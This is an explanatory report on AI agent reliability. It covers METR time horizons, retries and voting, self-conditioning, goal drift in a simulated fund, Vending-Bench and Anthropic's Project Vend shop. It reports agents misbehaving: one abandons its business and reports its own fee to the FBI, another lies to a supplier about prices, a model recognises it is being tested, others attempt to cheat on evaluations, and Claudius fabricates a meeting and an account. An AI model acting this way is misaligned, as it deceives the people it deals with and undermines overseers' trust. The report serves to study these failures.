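If two runs both end with the right booking, it may not matter whether they checked the fare or the seat first. On τ-bench, success depends only on the final state of the database. Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can help, since an agent that knows several ways to do a task may get around an obstacle, and a brainstorming tool should not give the same ideas every time. They suggest leaving the path out of the score where it doesn't matter. That would not help GPT-5.5 on GAIA, where its consistency is about 0.61 with or without the path.

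The order of steps matters when one step is supposed to authorise the next. An agent that opens a customer's account before checking their identity may make the right booking and still break a rule that protects other customers. It is also harder for a company to audit or undo what its agents do when their steps vary from run to run.

### What retries and voting can fix

An inconsistent agent is sometimes right, so running it several times should help if something can reliably pick out the best run. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared the best of four runs with their average in 76 configurations. The best was higher in all of them, by 19.4 points in one case. The best of four can never be lower than the average, but the size of the gap shows how much an agent could gain from reliable selection.

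With such a checker, three attempts would raise GPT-6 Astra's success rate on ShellBench from 62.5% to 75.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol passed nearly as often, 61.4% of the time, at an estimated $0.19 per attempt, so three Sol attempts cost about half as much as one $1.10 Astra attempt.

Voting needs no checker, but it works only if the agent is usually right. With three independent attempts, a majority vote raises a success rate of 80% to 90% but lowers a rate of 40% to 35%. On ShellBench, at least two of Astra's three attempts passed in 63.6% of cases, barely more than the 62.5% for a single attempt. If the wrong results all differed, choosing at random when there was no majority would add about four points. Getting most of the gain from retries requires a way to recognise the right result. Voting is also hard when the results are three sets of edited files that differ in many small ways.

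Hägele and colleagues found the same limit when they averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. In a quarter of Astra's cases on ShellBench, all three attempts failed, so a vote could only have chosen a failed attempt.

An imperfect checker can still help a great deal. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time, and a checker wrongly rejects 8% of good results and wrongly accepts 16% of bad ones. Those error rates are roughly the rates at which ShellBench's judge disagreed with people on individual criteria. If the agent retries until the checker accepts a result, about 90% of the accepted results will be good. But on a task that the agent always fails, repeated retries will eventually get a bad result accepted.

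An agent's own confidence is often a poor substitute for a checker. The Princeton study measured how often an agent was more confident about a success than about a failure, where guessing would give 0.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.54 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.74. Automated tests can check code, but a person or another model has to compare a rota or a restaurant recommendation with the evidence. The checker also has to look beyond a correct result, because 9.9% of the ShellBench attempts that met every criterion for correctness failed a safety criterion, for example by revealing private information.

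Retrying works only if the agent can start again from the same place, which is rarely possible once it has acted in the world. If the café's agent sends its milk order three times, the supplier will deliver three orders. On one ShellBench task about freight bills, 40% of submissions recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. An agent could draft that recommendation several times and compare the drafts, but it has to do this before the money leaves the account. Coding assistants became popular while they were still unreliable partly because a person could review each draft. An agent that issues refunds unattended needs another check before it acts.

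## METR's time horizons: why success falls as tasks get longer

ShellBench's tasks typically take an agent one to three minutes. Longer work gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, measures how success declines as tasks get longer. It gives each model a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would work on it, that the model completes with a given probability. In November 2026 the best models had a 50% horizon of about a working week. Their horizons at higher success rates are much shorter, and it is doubtful how far any of these figures apply to work that software cannot grade.

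### Timing people and fitting a curve

METR's main task set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores each result. To find out how long the tasks take, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid times this way and relied on an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

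An agent attempts every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The number α is higher for more capable agents, and β measures how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. METR reads off the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

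GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In a post that month in *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) gave its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. These two figures imply a β of about 0.57, so each doubling of task length cut GPT-5's odds of success by about 43%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an agent can keep working. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

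Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A working week, with wide margins

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
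| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about a working week |

The last figure comes from a new set of tasks that METR introduced on 20 November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks than the old one, along with some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figure for Astra, citing The Information, and puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 131 days (4.3 months) for models since 2023, and about 197 days for the whole period since 2019.

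The margins of error have grown along with the horizons. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR needs tasks that a model fails about half the time to locate the 50% point, and by early 2026 it had few that were hard enough. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. METR (2026) found that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat. R&D World reported 11.3 hours if the attempts counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes.

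The human times are uncertain too, especially for long tasks, where METR more often relies on estimates. Most of the times in the new set are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. If the recorded times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. METR's averages also include only successful attempts, and accounting for failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

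The doubling time is much more certain, and changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every model's horizon, but leaves the rate of growth unchanged. The growth rate could still be wrong if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

### How small risks add up

The simplest explanation for the decline is that long tasks have more steps. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of *s* is

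*n* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human working time and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of them. Success then declines like the radioactivity of a decaying element:

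chance of success = 2^(−*t* ÷ *h*)

where *h* is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would succeed on half of ten-hour tasks, a quarter of twenty-hour tasks and an eighth of thirty-hour tasks.

This model also fixes the ratios between horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is ln(0.8) ÷ ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times the 50% horizon. So an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours could work at 80% reliability on tasks of up to 3.2 hours. At 99% reliability, the limit would be about 9 minutes, so someone who needs near-certainty would have to divide a day's work into very small pieces.

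### Where the half-life model fails

Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data reasonably well, but it overestimates reliability on short tasks. It predicts that a model's 80% horizon will be 0.32 of its 50% horizon, which for GPT-5 would be 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. For OpenAI's o3, the 80% horizon was 20 minutes and the 50% horizon was 92 minutes, a ratio of 0.22.

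In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the constant rate after new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added one parameter to the model:

chance of success = 2^(−(*t* ÷ *h*)^*K*)

This is the half-life model when *K* is 1. When *K* is below 1, the risk of failure per minute is lower on longer tasks. GPT-5's two horizons imply a *K* of about 0.67. The table compares the two models and METR's own logistic curve for GPT-5.

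| | Constant failure rate | Declining failure rate | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 2 minutes | 14 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Success on a nine-hour task | 7% | 18% | 25% |

The last two models agree at 80% because both use METR's figure there. At 99%, one gives twice the horizon of the other, and the constant rate gives over eight times the lower figure. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks that nobody could solve would distort the result. The 9 minutes in Ord's example is therefore probably too high, but nobody knows the right figure.

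An agent's failure rate can decline over the course of a task even if the agent does not get better as it works. METR's data show which tasks an agent completed, and the curve comes from comparing short tasks with long ones. Suppose half the tasks in a set carry a constant 5% chance of failure per hour of human time, and the other half carry a constant 50% chance. The average risk is 27.5% in the first hour but only 6.7% in the sixth, because nearly all the attempts that have not yet failed are at the easier tasks.

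METR's results show a mixture of this sort. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% of sets of repeated runs to be all successes or all failures if the runs had been independent and had succeeded at the rates a logistic curve predicts. In fact, 83% were. An agent's failures depend a great deal on the task, and only partly on the run-to-run luck that the Princeton study measured.

Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for 26 AI models and found that tasks in this range were almost equally difficult. So it was much easier for AI to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. No statistical model in which the risk of failure accumulates steadily can reproduce this pattern. GPT-5's 80% horizon is in this range,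 so a small change in GPT-5's success rate on these tasks could change that horizon a lot.

### Errors that an agent repairs

In the formula *pⁿ*, every mistake makes the task fail, but agents can notice and correct mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can catch them by running its tests after each change. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do any harm. Only 0.1% of its steps then cause a failure, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Its 50% horizon grows tenfold, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

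This benefit depends on the mistake being visible and reversible. If the café's assistant types a supplier's price incorrectly, no test will fail, and the wrong price may affect a month of orders before anybody notices. Mistakes are probably easier to repair in METR's tasks than in most office work, because faulty programs often produce an error message.

An agent's earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Models got a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" stood for 47 and "river" for −12, the right totals after those two words would be 47 and 35.

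The researchers tested seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models went longer without a mistake, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked.

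Accuracy at each turn also fell as the conversation went on. Length alone could have caused this, so Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong, or all of them correct, and then measured its accuracy at turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

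With a fully correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length accounted for some of the decline. Models with over 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But all of these models did worse when the record contained planted errors, and more errors lowered their accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A likely cause is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has begun, so a record full of wrong sums raises the chance of another. Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier turns from the context reduced it.

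The researchers found the same effect in more realistic tests of agents, including GAIA. The simple formula *pⁿ* can therefore underestimate or overestimate an agent's real chance of finishing, because repair raises that chance and self-conditioning lowers it.

### Instructions that arrive a piece at a time

A conversation can go wrong even if nobody plants an error in it, as Philippe Laban and colleagues showed in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a mathematics problem into several pieces, and a simulated user revealed one piece per turn. In the café, this would be like asking for a rota, then adding in later messages that Maya cannot work on Tuesdays and that the bakery delivers on Wednesdays.

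Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction was split across several messages than when the models received it all at once. Putting all the pieces into a single message removed most of the loss, so the main problem was spreading them over several messages rather than splitting the text. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and keep building on it even when new information contradicted it. Their best results fell by only about 15%, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled.

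In both experiments, a model's own earlier text misled it. Sinha and colleagues planted that text, whereas in Laban's test the models produced it themselves by answering before they had enough information. Reasoning models of early 2025, including o3, lost about as much performance in Laban's test as the others did. The models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at waiting for information or asking for it.

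### What written reasoning changed

Reasoning did solve the problem in the running-total task. When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the right result instead of producing the most likely continuation. The models also worked on each turn afresh, without referring back to their earlier answers in their reasoning.

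This fits with the ARC-AGI-3 results, where models did worse when the harness removed useful reasoning. Whether a history helps or harms a model depends on whether it contains sound conclusions or mistakes. Compaction could therefore interrupt self-conditioning by removing old errors, or prolong it by copying them into the summary.

A model that is immune to self-conditioning may still not correct its earlier errors. In the running-total test, it gets credit for adding correctly to a wrong total. An agent that behaves the same way avoids further mistakes but still hands over accounts that contain the original error.

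Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. In another version of the test, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and measured how many it could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model they tried managed more than six, not even DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion weights. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on V3, managed over 100. The table gives the results for four leading models of 2025, with the success rate per step that each result would require if the model's errors were independent.

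| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied success per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Having a model answer several times and taking the majority vote barely helped. Longer reasoning was much more useful than repeated attempts.

### Whether small gains make long horizons

Sinha and colleagues argue that testing models on single steps gives an illusion of diminishing returns. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point per step, so they would look equally good on such a test, but GPT-5 could complete 18 times as many steps. The researchers argue that further investment in larger models and longer reasoning may be worthwhile because an agent's value depends on the length of the tasks it can finish.

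The arithmetic is correct, and it gives good reason to distrust single-step tests once scores approach 100%. But the gains are small only when measured in percentage points. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point but eliminates nine out of ten errors. An agent has to halve its error rate each time it doubles its horizon, so METR's steady exponential trend requires developers to keep reducing the error rate by the same proportion every few months. Developers have managed this so far, though nothing in the formula makes it easy.

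The formula is also more convincing for the running total than for real projects. Every step in the test is alike, and because the numbers can be added in any order, a model may not need to carry out 2,000 steps one after another. Real work contains a few steps that are much harder than the rest. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of tasks near its horizon. If it failed because it lacked an ability those tasks required, making fewer slips in the routine steps would not have helped. METR's rising horizons probably reflect both fewer slips and new abilities, but the curves don't show how much each contributed.

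### Clean tasks and messy work

METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day of somebody's job. Its human testers know as little about each task as the agents do, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the project might need much less time. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's original study, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

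A time horizon may not make sense for some kinds of work, because it requires that tasks which take people longer are also harder for AI. That holds well for METR's software tasks overall, but Nguyen and Fithian point to two other studies in which the link was weak, one on understanding videos and one on a wide range of economically useful tasks. If a model is as likely to fail a ten-minute task as a two-hour one, there is no meaningful length at which its success falls to 50%.

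The November update tried to measure less tidy work. In one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR, and its staff did not consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models probably do poorly on such work because developers cannot easily reward it in training. For example, it may take months to find out whether a model chose a good research direction.

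Models are improving at this work too. A year earlier, according to Faisal, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, while Claude Opus 5.5 was rated borderline. METR still has too few tasks of this kind to estimate how fast models are improving at them.

Faisal also reports that the writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to quantify the gap. Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to calculate 80% horizons on real work of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave roughly 11 and 5 hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. The comparison is rough, because the companies' staff chose the tasks and METR timed and graded work differently. People may also give an agent the jobs they find hardest to specify or do themselves. But OpenAI acknowledged in November that its models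 do less well on tasks from its own employees than on the easily checked ones in METR's original set, and the gap is large enough that it would remain even if either figure were considerably wrong.

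## Vending-Bench: a simulated business run for a year

METR's long tasks are usually also difficult, so an agent may fail one because it lacks some ability. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs, each decision is easy on its own. An agent runs a vending machine by ordering drinks and snacks, setting prices and paying a small daily fee. The hard part is to keep doing this sensibly for thousands of steps.

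### One machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the original version of the benchmark, which Andon Labs has since replaced. The agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day. It found wholesalers with a search engine and ordered by email, and GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies. A second agent stood in for a human worker, filling the machine and collecting the cash on request. A formula set each day's sales from prices, product variety, weather, the day of the week and the time of year.

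Each model had five runs. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and used about 25 million tokens. The context held only the latest 30,000 tokens, so the agent also had a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a database it could search by meaning. The score was the agent's net worth at the end, including unsold stock at its wholesale price. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task played for five hours.

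| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person on average but increased its net worth in only three of its five runs. Those three must have averaged a final net worth of at least $3,360, and in its worst run it sold nothing. The average also overstates its success, because much of the wealth was unsold stock. Only one of the leading models' runs ended with more than $500 in cash. In Sonnet's most valuable run, it kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage.

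A single human run cannot show how much people vary. The player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they tried.

### How a late delivery ended a business

Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent had ordered stock and treated it as delivered while it was still on its way. Confirmation emails gave an expected delivery date, and models often acted on the morning of that date as if the goods had already arrived. When Sonnet told the second agent to fill the machine, there was no stock to put in it. Waiting a few hours and checking again would have solved the problem.

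The agent concluded that the system had failed. It also wrongly believed that the run would end after ten days without sales, when the actual condition was ten days without paying the $2 daily fee. At message 193 it emailed an executive team to warn of imminent collapse, and at message 245 it announced that the business was closing. The fee continued, and the agent took this for theft. At message 359 it reported "an ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When the software prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead. By its own count it had lost $24 and still had $476. It never went back to work, and its last message, number 1,076, was empty.

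Most failures in other models began with the same misreading of a delivery. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent then spent about 1,300 messages describing its actions in plain sentences instead of calling the tools. In one Gemini 2.0 Flash run, the agent had given up by message 245 but later recovered. Around message 1,081, it noticed that the delivery email, which had been in its inbox for much of that time, was dated after its attempt to stock the machine. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

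### Whether a full context window was to blame

Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents broke down when their context filled up. For each model, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the history reached 30,000 tokens.

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Context full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
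| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.167, where 1 would be a perfect match. The paper cites this as evidence that growing input alone does not explain the breakdowns. But without Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation among the other eight models is 0.81. Even that higher correlation would not show that full contexts cause breakdowns, because a model that uses few tokens per simulated day fills its context later and also gets through more days before its 2,000 messages run out.

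The individual cases are more persuasive. Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its context was full, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its context was full. Sonnet's 18-day breakdown came so early that the delivery email was probably still in its context. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with contexts of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with more context. That experiment used one weak model and five runs per setting, so it is only mild evidence.

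An agent can therefore break down without filling its context, but memory could still play a part in some failures. Once the context is full, the software drops the oldest messages, so an agent loses any supplier details it has not written down. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries on its scratchpad and never read them back. A model can also misuse a history that still fits. After Sonnet had written that its business was dead, it reread that statement before each new step, much as the models in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test reread their own wrong sums.

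### Goal drift in a simulated investment fund

Experiments on goal drift, an agent's gradual departure from its instructions, have tried to separate the effect of a history's length from that of its content. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated fund. In one version, the agent had instructions to maximise profit but received emails and news articles urging it to cut carbon emissions. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit for a set number of steps and then return to its main goal of cutting emissions.

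The drift score compares each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its score is 0.2. The researchers ran each setting 20 times. Under pressure to abandon profit, the models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 with plain instructions. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced drift sharply. In the harder version, strong wording was not enough to prevent drift in most models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps spent on the temporary goal, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted after 64 steps, or over 90,000 tokens. The same Claude model had reported its daily fee to the FBI in Vending-Bench, so steadiness in one long task does not guarantee it in another.

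Arike and colleagues tested the effect of length alone by replacing the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most drift scores fell substantially. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with meaningless text. Drift now rose with the number of these replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, even when it conflicts with the instructions at the top of the context. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

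Newer models resist the pressure but can still drift if they continue from a history that contains drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with ten runs per setting, found practically no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models continued for ten steps from a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. In the version with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but did not sell the stocks they had inherited. In a simpler simulation of a hospital emergency room, most models recovered.

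All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. If later models have the same weakness, a developer who starts a long job with a cheap model and then switches to a stronger one may carry over the first model's mistakes.

### The harder version and the models of late 2026

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the business to a year, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and, on average, 60 to 100 million tokens of output. Suppliers may overcharge or cheat, deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can close, and customers demand refunds. Agents now have better tools for notes and reminders. The score is now the bank balance alone, so unsold stock no longer counts. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the context is limited to 69,000 tokens and trimmed automatically, so agents still cannot rely on a million-token window.

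The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with a September post, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The averages come from five or six runs per model.

| Model | Average final balance | Spread, where listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | ± $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | ± $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | ± $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | – |
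| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | ± $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | – |

The best models have become much steadier. In the original test, the standard deviation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results was at least 63% of its average. Astra's spread is 7% of its average if the listed figure is a standard deviation, and about 15% if it is a standard error. The two versions of the test are scored on different things, but the change is too large for that to explain all of it. Andon Labs also observes that the top models keep using their tools at a constant rate all year, whereas in 2025 every model's activity declined. The models could still improve a lot, since Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

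Newer models do not always earn more. 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and that Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only twelfth in November. Fable recognised the test and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly. It is unclear whether its suspicion made it timid, but a low score of this kind is poor evidence that a model forgets things.

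Some models also lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda and soon after told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true price was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. The rule is necessary because, in the company's words, "models misremember prices all the time".

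### Project Vend, a real shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same idea with real customers. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with employees over the messaging service Slack, while Andon Labs staff filled the fridge. Its full history was too long for the context window, so it had tools for keeping notes.

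The shop lost money. Anthropic reports that Claudius sold metal cubes below cost and, for a time, told customers to pay into an account it had invented. When an employee questioned giving staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of customers, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, its notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius was told at the meeting that it had been made to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius then returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

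Anthropic attributed many of the mistakes to missing scaffolding, meaning better prompts and business tools. *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop. Claudius could now track customers and orders in a database, see what it had paid for each item, set reminders and collect payment before ordering. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

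A second agent acted as chief executive, with less success. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, so the executive shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Fixed procedures helped more, such as requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. This made prices higher and waits longer, but the quotes more realistic.

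### Steadier models or better scaffolding

Project Vend does not show whether the model, the tools or the instructions mattered most, because Anthropic changed all three together. The employees who were its customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts.

The simulations are better evidence of the model's contribution, since every model gets the same tools. On Vending-Bench 2, results range from $35 for Grok 4.3 to over $15,000 for Astra. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found large differences. Five recent models each managed 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, in three runs that each started with 40,000 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000 yuan on average, and the others with between 92,000 and 148,000. All 15 runs made money, so none collapsed as Sonnet had in 2025.

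Consistency alone did not make a model successful. Claude Sonnet 5.5's results varied by 11% of their average, the same as GPT-6.1 Sol's, but it ended with only a third as much money. Kimi K3 was the least successful and the least consistent, with results that varied by 46%. A simple program that used standard inventory formulas and no language model made 211,000 yuan, more than four of the five models. This is a good argument for leaving routine restocking to ordinary software.

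The models also had a notebook that lasted through compaction, but they could still repeat mistakes. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash made four requests to send out more units of a product than the warehouse held, received an error and corrected the order. On day 168 it repeated the same four requests and the same correction. Shi and colleagues suggest testing agents that must explicitly check the state of the warehouse and store lasting changes to their policy. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead trains a separate agent to guide models back when they drift, without changing the models themselves.

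Scaffolding is most useful against mistakes that a developer can foresee, such as selling below cost or shipping goods that are not in stock. Avoiding other mistakes depends on the model's judgement. In Project Vend's second phase, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, a case that a checklist for an office snack shop would be unlikely to cover. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions.

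## The dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

In the week OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president said the AGI era had begun, and the head of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. Critics replied that Astra still could not learn from experience and might not be reliable outside well-defined tests. Both sides mostly accepted the same test results but disagreed about what AGI means and which missing abilities should disqualify a system.

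### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the press briefing, where Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might later see Astra as the model that marked its arrival. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

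Brockman was vaguer about the date in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said the model that crosses most people's threshold for AGI might be the previous one, Astra or the next. He also gave part of a definition, saying the real question is whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to that person's needs. He considered it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes.

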